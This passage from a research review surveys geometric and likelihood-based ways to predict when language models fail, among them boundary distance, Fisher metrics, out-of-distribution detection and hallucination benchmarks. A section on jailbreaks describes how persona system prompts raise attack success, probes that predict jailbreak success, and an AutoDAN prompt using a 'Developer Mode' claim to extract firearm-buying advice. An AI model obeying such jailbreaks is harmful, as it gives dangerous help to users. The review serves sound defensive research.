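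The first difficulty was the larger number of choices. Liu and colleagues point out in their conference slides that ImageNet has about 1,000 classes, while Llama-3.2-3B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Most of these tokens would make absurd continuations, and the distances to their boundaries add noise. Liu and colleagues therefore average the distance over only the k highest-scoring alternatives to the top token, then over all the tokens in the response. When there are more than two tokens to choose from, the formula gives a lower bound on the distance to each alternative, because the alternative must outscore every other token, not just the top one. The formula is exact for the alternative with the nearest boundary.

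They also divide each distance by z's distance from the centre of the training data. They could not compute that centre, so they used the point where the scores of all tokens are as close to equal as possible. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has no biases, this point is the origin. The score for a single rival then equals the cosine of the angle between z and w₁ − w₂, which is about 0.89 in the example above. Doubling z would double its distance to the boundary but leave the cosine unchanged, so the final score no longer measures how far the embedding can move before the token changes.

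The table gives AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones. CSQA tests common sense, GSM8K school mathematics, and AQuA algebra. The last column shows the best of the other existing methods, some of which compare several answers to the same question.

| Model | Test | Boundary distance | Perplexity | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | CSQA | 0.692 | 0.632 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 0.764 | 0.696 | 0.743 |
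| Llama-3.2-3B | AQuA | 0.762 | 0.729 | 0.715 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | CSQA | 0.725 | 0.619 | 0.680 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.772 | 0.715 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AQuA | 0.782 | 0.717 | 0.742 |

Boundary distance scores best in every row, and computing it adds less than 1 millisecond per token. But its lead is small, and the AQuA test has only 254 questions. For Llama on CSQA, a wrong answer gets a more doubtful score than a right one in only 69% of pairs. Nearly all of that signal comes from the gap between the top two tokens, since using one rival token gave 68.6% and using 1,000 gave 69.2%.

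Liu and colleagues add that the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long. The full score is also available only after the model has written its answer, so an operator could use it to withhold a doubtful answer but not to rate a prompt in advance.

### Letting the output set the scale

Boundary distance also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose an engineer multiplies the first coordinate of every final embedding by 10 and divides every weight applied to it by 10. The model's outputs stay the same, but in the example, z becomes (20, 1), w₁ − w₂ becomes (0.3, 4), and the distance to the boundary rises from 2 to about 2.5. Picozzi (2026) makes the general point in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* that the same behaviour is compatible with many different sets of straight-line distances.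 Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem because the covariance matrix changes along with the coordinates. However, it scales each direction by the spread of the data, which may have little to do with the output.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that two embeddings should count as close if they lead to similar outputs. The output here is the set of probabilities that the model gives to all possible next tokens. A standard measure of the difference between two such sets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, show how to apply this to an earlier layer. If δh is a small step in that layer's representation space, then

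KL ≈ ½ δhᵀ G δh, where G = Jᵀ H J.

The matrix J describes how the final embedding moves when the earlier one does. H, the Fisher information, describes how the next-token probabilities respond when the final embedding moves. It is large in directions that shift probability between tokens that are both fairly likely. G combines the two to measure a step at the earlier layer by how much it changes the output. Researchers call G the pullback Fisher metric because it carries the Fisher information back to that layer. Some nonzero steps have zero length, so G is not always a metric in the strict sense.

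Wang and colleagues measured how many directions matter to the next token. Their count would equal the full number of coordinates if every direction mattered equally, and 1 if only one mattered. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 coordinates, the typical count ranged from 18 to 131 depending on the layer. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096, it was between 3 and 6, although the approximation they used for these models kept only 50 directions. This strongly supports the premise that most directions are irrelevant, at least to the next token.

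Wang and colleagues also tested the metric in practice by shifting embeddings to change the form of a verb, for example from "run" to "runs". Shifts chosen with G disturbed unrelated predictions less than straight-line shifts did, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama and 2.5 in Qwen. The figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers. At the deepest layers tested, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

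Output-based distances are also more consistent across models. Picozzi ran ten models on the same texts and checked whether the models ranked pairs of texts in the same order from near to far. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for distances between outputs and 0.62 for distances between middle-layer embeddings.

### Sensitivity and error

The KL formula is accurate only for small steps. In the two-token example, the scores differ by 10, which gives the first token a probability of 0.99995. For the step of length 2 that reaches the boundary, the formula predicts a KL divergence of about 0.002, but the true value is 0.69, about 300 times larger. The prediction is too low because small movements around z barely change the output, and the formula extrapolates from them all the way to the boundary. Hamlet's warning about curves that rise sharply between two tests also applies here.

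For small steps in real models, the formula is very accurate. Picozzi compared predicted and measured changes in 99 cases across 11 models, and the median ratio was 1.000. Accuracy falls as steps grow. Picozzi also used the metric to predict how much choosing a step with G, instead of in a straight line, would reduce its side effects. At three increasing step sizes, the measured reduction averaged 92%, 86% and 76% of the predicted reduction.

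Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the error in the formula stays below a chosen limit. In their simulations, typical steps were between 82 and 1,183 times longer than this radius. The direction of the step was still almost exactly right, which is enough to change a verb, but a safety margin also requires an accurate length.

A more basic limitation is that the formula doesn't include the correct answer. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) proposes Fisher information as a measure of robustness and defines it as an average over the model's own predictions. A model that confidently approves a 500 g dose of paracetamol therefore looks robust by this measure, as it would if judged by a large safe radius. An open-ended request for a story may look fragile because many different first words would do equally well.

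Sensitivity could still be a symptom of error. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) proposes that small disturbances to the input embeddings barely change the training signal when the model has learned a fact securely, but change it a lot when the model is confident in a falsehood. Liu and colleagues also report from earlier work that wrong answers are more sensitive than right ones to noise added in the middle layers. If this pattern is widespread, sensitivity would be a useful warning sign. But the geometry doesn't guarantee the pattern, so researchers would have to check it for each model and each kind of error.

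### A refusal axis learned from jailbreaks

Researchers can make the distance reflect right and wrong by labelling examples. In the influential paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), for example, Andy Arditi and colleagues linked a chatbot's refusals to one direction in its representation space. An embedding's position along such a direction might show how close the chatbot is to complying with a harmful request.

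In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. They kept the attack and the harmful request fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Five system prompts each described a personality: open, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable or neurotic. For comparison, they also ran the attacks without these descriptions.

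Some of the descriptions greatly changed how often attacks succeeded, though none had anything to do with safety. One attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded for 2% of requests under the default settings and for 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. The same description made no difference to another attack, AutoDAN, which succeeded for 16% of requests either way. Without a jailbreak, the models complied with none of the harmful requests under any of the system prompts.

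Park and colleagues then looked for a matching pattern in the embeddings of Llama-2-13B. They used one attack and 50 harmful requests, each under the six conditions, for a total of 300 examples. The jailbreak succeeded in nearly a fifth of them. For each example, they took the embedding of the last input token, just before the model began its answer, and trained a probe to tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones. The probe's weights define an axis, and an embedding's position along it is the score.

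On held-out examples, the score had an AUROC of 0.971 to 0.976, depending on the layer. Across the six conditions, the average score also rose with the attack's success rate, with a correlation of 0.94. The score can warn of a failure before the model generates any output, which boundary distance cannot do.

These results may be inflated because the 300 examples are 50 requests repeated six times. Unless all six copies of each request were kept on the same side of the split between training and test data, the probe was trained on some of the test requests. The correlation of 0.94 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any score that separates successes from failures will tend to have a higher average in a group with more successes.

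A harder test used 15 role descriptions that people had shared online, such as an English tutor and a philosophy tutor. With the axis learned from the personality prompts, AUROC fell to 0.890 and the correlation to 0.61. Training a new probe on the role descriptions raised these to 0.943 and 0.85, so the first axis had probably picked up some features peculiar to the personality prompts, a possibility Park and colleagues acknowledge. They also caution that they have not shown that the axis plays a causal role. Successful jailbreaks lie farther along it, but moving an embedding along it might not make a jailbreak succeed.

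### One axis or several

An axis learned from one attack might miss jailbreaks that work differently. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, therefore look for a separate explanation of each jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, starts with a request that the model refused and a jailbreak version of it that succeeded. It then searches for a small set of changes to the jailbreak's embeddings that makes the model refuse.

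LOCA describes these changes with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an embedding down into a few directions from a large collection. People can often match these directions to a recognizable topic or idea. The search has three steps:

1. For each token and each direction, LOCA estimates how much closer to a refusal the output would move if the jailbreak's value took on the refused request's value.
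2. It makes the most promising replacement.
3. It runs the rest of the model again, updates the estimates and repeats the process.

In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored refusal after six to eight replacements on average, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20. Kumar and Ahuja count a refusal as restored if the first token of the answer matches that of the original refusal, but they found that this test is sometimes wrong. Because LOCA intervenes on the embeddings, it provides causal evidence that the study of system prompts lacks.

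One AutoDAN jailbreak prompt contained a claim that Llama was in "Developer Mode" and a request for ways to buy illegal firearms. Two replacements in a middle layer were enough to counter the jailbreak. One strengthened a direction associated with harmful requests, and the other weakened a direction associated with harmless requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak had partly made the request resemble a programming question. Attacks that rely on role-play or translation might work through other directions.

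A single axis is still possible despite this variety, because different attacks could start by changing different directions and still end by weakening the same refusal signal. The tokens LOCA changed are consistent with this. In Llama's early layers, it mostly changed tokens in the user's request. In the middle layers, it shifted towards the fixed tokens that follow the request, the part of the prompt Park and colleagues took their embeddings from.

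But whether the distance tracks failure depends on which property the axis captures. Kumar and Ahuja cite evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, including a study in which the model's embeddings correctly marked the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. An axis for harmfulness would flag most of those requests, but also the harmful requests that the model was about to refuse.

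LOCA cannot itself provide a warning, because it needs a jailbreak that has already succeeded and the original request that the model refused.

### The price of needing examples

Fitting a distance to one kind of failure requires defining that failure, and even a familiar label such as "hallucination" can cover several kinds. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2026) generated text in which properties associated with hallucination, such as irrelevance and incoherence, varied separately. Different geometric scores detected different kinds of hallucination. Many of the scores also shifted when the subject changed, for instance to mathematics. A simple correction for these shifts raised AUROC by 0.34 when the test mixed several subjects, which suggests that a threshold set on one subject may be unreliable on another.

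Developers can produce many labelled jailbreaks because attacks are easy to run and their results are fairly easy to judge. They have far fewer examples of rare failures and none of failures that nobody has noticed. More data on known failures may not help, since trained detectors can lose accuracy when the inputs change, as Liu and colleagues note. Boundary distance and the pullback metric don't need labels, but they don't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. The refusal axis makes a similar distinction, but only for the kind of failure in its training data. For example, there is no reason to expect an axis fitted to 300 attempts to jailbreak Llama-2-13B to give a warning when the same model approves a 500 g dose of paracetamol.

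## The case that distance and likelihood answer a different question

Other researchers doubt that the right distance would separate the inputs a model can handle from those it can't, as both approaches described so far assume. A distance measures how atypical an embedding is, and a likelihood measures how common similar data are. Neither shows whether an input comes from a new source, much less whether the model will get it wrong.

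Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this argument most fully in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They call the use of ordinary classifiers to detect foreign inputs "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". Most of their evidence comes from image classifiers.

### A classifier that never learned about dogs

Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it labelled 95% of new ones correctly. When they showed it dogs, the embeddings almost entirely overlapped those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance from the training classes detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Nothing in its training encouraged the classifier to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs, because it could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without them.

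No rescaling of an embedding can separate points that coincide. To find out how often larger networks have this problem, Li and colleagues built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on embeddings of both ordinary and foreign images. A real detector would not have the foreign ones. They took the embeddings from four networks trained on ImageNet and the foreign images from three other collections. They called any shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible error and attributed it to features the network had never learned. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a classifier with curved boundaries might do better than a linear one. But a detector that has never seen the foreign images is unlikely to beat one trained on them. On the hardest collection, which shows objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the oracle's AUROC stayed below 0.95 even for a very large network pretrained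 on internet-scale data.

### Useful directions that only hindsight reveals

An embedding may separate ordinary inputs from foreign ones and still give a poor distance, because variation in irrelevant directions can hide the difference. Suppose an embedding has 768 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and foreign inputs differ only in the first, where their mean is 3 instead of 0. Distance from the ordinary mean along that coordinate alone has an AUROC of 0.97. Over all 768 coordinates, the squared distance averages 768 for ordinary inputs and 777 for foreign ones, but its standard deviation is about 39 in each group, so the AUROC falls to 0.56.

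Li and colleagues measured the size of this effect in the same four networks. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the ordinary and foreign embeddings together. They then kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing with hindsight the number that gave Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, the more modern designs tested, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues designed for this problem, either made little difference for the transformers or made detection worse.

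In one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for detecting objects outside ImageNet's classes made the network worse at detecting pictures of textures and of plants and animals. Tuning a distance to one source of unfamiliar images may therefore make it worse at detecting images from another.

Training on examples of foreign inputs has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines, and a third class meant to cover everything else, whose only examples were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognized bottles and cans as foreign but often failed to recognize hamsters and mice as foreign, since they look more like porcupines than like cups.

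### Likelihoods that pointed the wrong way

A generative model of ordinary data assigns a likelihood to any input, and that likelihood can be high even when the input is unlike the training data. Around 2018, several groups found that models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, often gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists an AUROC of 0.091 for the likelihoods of one diffusion model on this test, where chance is 0.5.

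The same problem occurs with text. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, further trained the language model GPT-2 on sentence pairs from Multi-NLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and then scored altered pairs by perplexity. When they added "and true is true" five times to the first sentence, the AUROC was 0.196, which means the padded pairs usually had lower perplexity than the untouched ones. For pairs in which the second sentence repeated the first with one word replaced by its opposite, the AUROC was 0.045. Repetition lowers perplexity because it is easy to predict, and Arora and colleagues warn that attackers could use it to get past a detector.

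GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a better model might avoid these particular errors. Many researchers blamed the early failures on inaccurate likelihood estimates. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) concluded in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect estimate would not solve the problem.

### A perfect density depends on the coordinates

Suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 throughout, so x = 0.1 and x = 0.9 look equally ordinary. Now suppose an engineer records y = x² instead. The density of y is 1 / (2√y), which is 5 at the first point, where y = 0.01, and about 0.56 at the second, where y = 0.81. The densities now differ ninefold because squaring crowds values near 0 together and spreads out values near 1, even though the data are the same and anyone can recover x from y.

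The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. If f is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, then

new density at f(x) = old density at x / |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of f's slopes and its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x.

Le Lan and Dinh propose that, given unlimited data, whether a detector flags an input as anomalous should not depend on an invertible change of coordinates, because such a change neither adds nor removes information. Density-based detectors violate this principle. One change of coordinates makes the density equal everywhere, so no input looks unusual. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, for any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, a change to just one coordinate can make the density equal to that score at every point. In two or more dimensions, another change can swap the densities of an ordinary point and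 an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

Coordinates can mislead even when nobody designed them to. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image of 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. (The paper gives a far smaller share for white, but the densities it reports require about one in 1,000.) A viewer would pick out the white pixels, but a perfect density model flags only the dark grey ones. The black pixels are about 1,000 times as common as the white ones, but they are spread over a region of colour space 1,000 times as large, so both have the same density.

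Typicality, the idea behind T3, requires a similar choice of what to measure. The centre of a cloud of points in 1,024 dimensions has an atypical length, but the average of its coordinates is 0, which is typical. Li and colleagues point out that there is no obvious reason to judge typicality by one of these quantities rather than the other.

Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their proofs don't apply directly to text. A language model assigns each sequence of tokens a probability, not a density, and relabelling the tokens leaves that probability unchanged. Someone still has to decide how finely to divide the possibilities, for instance by choosing the tokens or the language. Li and colleagues illustrate how this division affects probability with a collection of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If half the animals are dogs and the breeds within each species are equally common, a model that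 learns the frequency of each breed gives any one dog breed a hundredth of the probability of a cat breed, although both belong to the collection. Similarly, a correct answer that people can word in a thousand natural ways may have a low probability in each wording.

### What a likelihood leaves out

Choosing good coordinates would not complete the calculation. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is foreign are

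[p(x | foreign) / p(x | ordinary)] × [share of foreign inputs / share of ordinary inputs].

A model of ordinary data supplies only p(x | ordinary). The ratio in the first bracket doesn't depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor.

Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. Ordinary data follow a bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and foreign data follow the same curve centred at 2. A perfect model of the ordinary data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred at −3, gives lower likelihoods to larger values of x over nearly the whole range of the data. That happens to be the best ordering for this task, so the AUROC rises to 0.92. If the foreign data are centred at −2 instead, the perfect model's AUROC is still 0.86, but the wrong model's falls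 to 0.08. The best ordering depends on where the foreign data lie, and the ordinary data contain no information about that.

Real embeddings show the same conflict. Mahalanobis distance fits a bell-shaped cluster to each class, using the covariance measured in the training data. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced that covariance with a generic one, the clusters described ordinary embeddings increasingly poorly, but detection of images from outside the training distribution steadily improved.

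Lily Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, assumed in 2021 that ordinary and foreign data never overlap. A perfect model would then give foreign inputs a density of zero, so every missed detection would come from a faulty estimate. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even a little random noise in either kind of data makes them overlap. They prefer methods that compare two densities, because an engineer using them must state how anomalies are likely to be distributed.

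Bayes' rule also gives the odds that the model will fail on x, if "wrong" and "right" replace "foreign" and "ordinary". Calculating those odds requires the distribution of failures, which engineers can estimate from examples of failure or assume, but can't get from a reference set of ordinary inputs alone.

### Whether distances have the same fault

Distances between embeddings, like distances to a decision boundary, change when an engineer rescales a coordinate and adjusts the next layer's weights to compensate. Suppose a new prompt has the embedding (10, 10), and the reference set contains prompt A at (16, 8) and prompt B at (3, 10). The table shows how multiplying the second coordinate by 10 affects the new prompt's distance to each.

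| Distance from the new prompt | Euclidean, before | Euclidean, after | Cosine, before | Cosine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 6.3 | 20.9 | 0.051 | 0.0048 |
| Prompt B | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.120 | 0.0024 |

By both measures, the nearest neighbour is prompt A before the change and prompt B afterwards. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a quantity that changes while the model's function stays the same is a property of the chosen parameters, not of the model.

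Some parts of a language model can be rescaled more freely than others. When the model relates one token to another, it computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and uses only their dot product. Yao and colleagues show that in the standard design, an engineer can apply any invertible linear change to the queries and a compensating one to the keys without changing the dot product, so angles between queries have no fixed meaning. That change does not affect the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its result and from which detectors usually take their embeddings.

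*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) examines recommender systems, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings. Under one common training rule, stretching a coordinate of the user embeddings and shrinking the same coordinate of the item embeddings changes neither the predictions nor the training loss. In the simplest version of the model, one such rescaling makes the cosine similarity between any two different items exactly zero. A second training rule, which penalizes large user and large item embeddings separately, gives unique cosine similarities, but Steck and colleagues note that these need not be the most meaningful ones. They proved these results only for linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

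Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to training. If developers hold every embedding at length one during training, coordinates can no longer be rescaled freely, because stretching one would change the lengths. Encoders built for comparing sentences, such as those in T3, are usually trained this way. Bouhsine argues that scaling embeddings to length one after training does not undo the distortion, because the arbitrary stretching has already altered the angles. Müller and Hein nevertheless found that scaling after training improves detection, so the step can evidently help in practice without making the geometry unique.

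Other researchers look for coordinates they can justify. In 2023, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed the causal inner product, which redefines angles so that concepts that can vary independently, such as male–female and English–French, lie at right angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a change of coordinates that leaves the model's output probabilities the same. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) says the original method handles only binary concepts that a single output token can express. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) chooses a different inner product, which places its own basic units of representation at right angles. Both proposals remove the arbitrariness by adding an assumption about concepts. Like the pullback metric,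 neither depends on whether the model's outputs are correct.

Mahalanobis distance doesn't change under any invertible linear map of the embeddings, including rescaling. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, if two sets of final embeddings and token weights give identical output probabilities, an invertible linear map connects the embeddings. Their Mahalanobis distances therefore agree, even where their cosine distances don't. The match is exact only for the plain formula. Barkley and colleagues, for example, add a constant to each variance to keep the calculation stable, and the effect of that constant depends on the units.

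A curved change of coordinates can alter which points are farther from the centre. If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the points 0.1 and 0.9 both have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.92 from the centre. Measured in y = x², their squared distances are 1.18 and 2.56. The step from one layer of a network to the next is usually curved, so which of two prompts is farther out can depend on the layer, even when both layers contain the same information.

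How much this matters depends on how engineers use the distance. A deployed model's weights stay fixed from one prompt to the next, so engineers can record its distances and failures and check whether the two are correlated. But they can't assume that a threshold of, say, 30 will mean the same thing in another layer or after retraining.

### One score for several kinds of shift

Inputs that are unusual in different ways can also have the same distance. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of CIFAR-10 photograph classifiers on five kinds of foreign image: mirror images, photographs with 20% of their pixels blacked out, butterflies, handwritten digits, and photographs altered slightly to make a classifier err. Mahalanobis distance separated foreign from ordinary images with an average AUROC of 0.84, but a small network trained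 to name the kind of image from the distance alone was right only 50% of the time. With ImageNet as the ordinary data and five other kinds of foreign image, its accuracy was 19%.

They also prove that for almost any single-number test, some different kinds of foreign data produce exactly the same scores. Their alternative tests how well a diffusion model reconstructs an image, using several error measures at many noise levels. It reached 71% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as a combination of ten existing scores, and 62% on ImageNet, where the combination reached 34%.

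A nearness-to-failure score doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of shift, so the proof alone is no objection to one. It could give mirror images and butterflies the same value if the model were equally likely to fail on both. The experiment raises a more specific worry, that inputs with similar scores may differ in how likely the model is to fail on them. Across several detectors, the mirror images and the altered photographs both scored close to ordinary images, while butterflies and digits scored as much stranger. A classifier may well label a mirrored cat correctly, but the altered photographs were designed to produce mistakes.

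### Larger models detect foreign inputs better

The most direct reply to the critics is that better representations give better detectors. Barkley and colleagues used models without fine-tuning and fitted Mahalanobis distance to unlabelled ordinary data. They tested three sizes of the image model DINOv3 and three of the language model Qwen3 (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters). The table shows AUROC for some of their tests.

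| Ordinary data | Foreign data | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ImageNet classes | SSB-hard, similar classes | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | NINCO, other classes | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, similar photographs | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| Requests to a virtual assistant | Requests outside its scope | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.903 |
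| Film reviews | Texts from other collections | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.951 |

Model size helped most on the hard tests, and the choice of detector mattered less in larger models. Barkley and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with ReSCOPED, a more elaborate score that uses a small diffusion model to examine the data around each embedding. On the ImageNet tests, the average gap between the two shrank from 0.093 with the smallest DINOv3 to 0.005 with the largest. ReSCOPED adds about 5 milliseconds when the largest Qwen3 model processes a prompt, so an operator could run it before the model starts to answer.

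The trend is real but uneven. Detection of house numbers got slightly worse as models grew, and BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 0.965 on film reviews with the same method, higher than any of the Qwen3 models. Four billion parameters is also small for a language model in 2026, so it is unclear how far the trend extends.

These results answer part of Li and colleagues' argument. If a classifier has seen only airplanes, cats and trucks, nothing in its training leads it to represent dogs separately, but a model trained on a large share of the internet has probably seen many dogs. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining helps, but caution that some of the gain may come from pretraining on the supposedly foreign classes. They found that AUROC rose sharply for networks pretrained on those classes.

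As models get larger, a prompt's difference from the reference set may also become a weaker sign that the model will fail on it. Larger models are better at detecting such prompts, and they are usually better at answering them too. If both trends continue, a growing share of correctly flagged prompts will be ones the model would have answered well.

### Foreign inputs and wrong answers

Li and colleagues test whether scores detect foreign inputs, not whether they predict errors. The two tasks are the same when the model has no label for the foreign inputs' classes. A classifier whose only labels are "airplane", "cat" and "truck" gets every dog wrong, so the AUROC of 0.537 means that Mahalanobis distance also barely predicted those errors.

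Detecting that a text comes from a new source is different from predicting an error when the model can still give the right answer. Arora and colleagues measured both detection and accuracy, so their results show this difference. They trained classifiers on one collection of texts and tested them on another with the same or a closely related task. To detect the change, they used GPT-2's perplexity and the classifier's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gave to any label. The first three rows concern positive and negative reviews, and the other two concern pairs of sentences like those in Multi-NLI.

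| Training texts | Foreign texts | Perplexity AUROC | Confidence AUROC | Accuracy on ordinary texts | Accuracy on foreign texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.987 | 0.575 | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.989 | 0.859 | 98.2% | 88.9% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.779 | 0.671 | 95.5% | 95.4% |
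| SNLI | RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 | 90.1% | 67.5% |
| RTE | SNLI | 0.812 | 0.451 | 75.1% | 82.0% |

Perplexity separated the business reviews from the SST-2 film reviews almost perfectly, yet the classifier did slightly better on the business reviews. An operator who withheld the classifier's answer for every review flagged by perplexity would have lost thousands of correct answers and prevented hardly any extra mistakes.

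Confidence was much worse than perplexity at detecting foreign text but a better guide to lost accuracy. Arora and colleagues tested 12 such pairs of collections. In the five where accuracy fell by more than 6 points, confidence detected foreign text with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. In the other seven, its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.67. The ranges for perplexity overlapped almost completely, at 0.68 to 0.99 in the first group and 0.76 to 0.99 in the second. These results show that a score can fail to detect foreign inputs because the model still gets them right, but they compare whole collections, so they don't show how well confidence picks out individual mistakes.

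Some of Li and colleagues' evidence against confidence scores may therefore count in the scores' favour. They tested BART, a language model trained on Multi-NLI, on sentence pairs from SNLI, which has the same task but takes its sentences from image captions. BART's confidence was so high that a threshold accepting 95% of ordinary pairs failed to flag at least 95% of the SNLI pairs. But a different model, which Arora and colleagues trained on Multi-NLI, classified about 80% of the SNLI pairs correctly, only 4 points below its accuracy on ordinary pairs. If BART did about as well, it classified most of the unflagged pairs correctly.

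The argument about overlapping embeddings applies to errors too. If a model's embeddings of the prompts it answers wrongly coincide with those of the prompts it answers correctly, no distance between embeddings can separate them. The argument about irrelevant directions also applies, since the directions that reveal one kind of error may be useless for another. The refusal axis that lost accuracy when the system prompts changed is a mild example. But the conclusion that a score has failed whenever it doesn't distinguish inputs by source does not carry over to errors. An imperfect score with no theory behind it could still be useful if errors became more common as it rose, and only a test on the model's own errors can establish that.

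## Hallucinations: whether errors look unusual to the model

An embedding distance can warn of a false answer only if the model's internal state is unusual when it gives that answer, and that state may be ordinary. Suppose a user asks when an obscure painter was born, and the model answers 1843 when the right year is 1847. Both are plausible years for a painter's birth, so the wrong answer will not look unusual unless the embeddings also reflect how well the model learned the year in training.

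### Forty-six scores on four tasks

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 scores on the answers of three open models: Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. They used four tasks, which makes 12 pairs of task and model:

- RAGTruth gives the model documents to summarize, describe or answer questions about. Human annotators marked every statement that the documents don't support, and one such statement makes the answer an error.
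- PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions based on Wikipedia, without showing the model the article.
- LongWiki asks for long answers. An answer counts as an error if it contains too few claims that Wikipedia supports or too many that it doesn't.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about things that don't exist. The error is to play along.

A larger language model graded the last three tasks. Replacing it with a different grader hardly changed how the scores ranked.

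For Mahalanobis distance, Agnimo and colleagues represented each answer by the average of its tokens' embeddings and built the reference set from 1,000 other queries in the same task. For relative Mahalanobis distance, they subtracted from this the answer's distance to a large sample of web text. Each distance was among the bottom five scores in 10 of the 12 pairs. Robust density estimation, a variant that first reduces the number of dimensions and limits the influence of outliers, was in the bottom five in 7.

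The table shows AUROC for telling errors from sound answers, averaged over the three models.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
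| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that these distances measure how typical an answer is. The model produces hallucinations in the same way as everything else it writes, so they aren't necessarily atypical. The results on PreciseWikiQA fit this explanation well. A wrong name or date was no farther from the centre than a right one, and AUROC was about 0.5 for all three distances.

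### Errors that looked more ordinary than right answers

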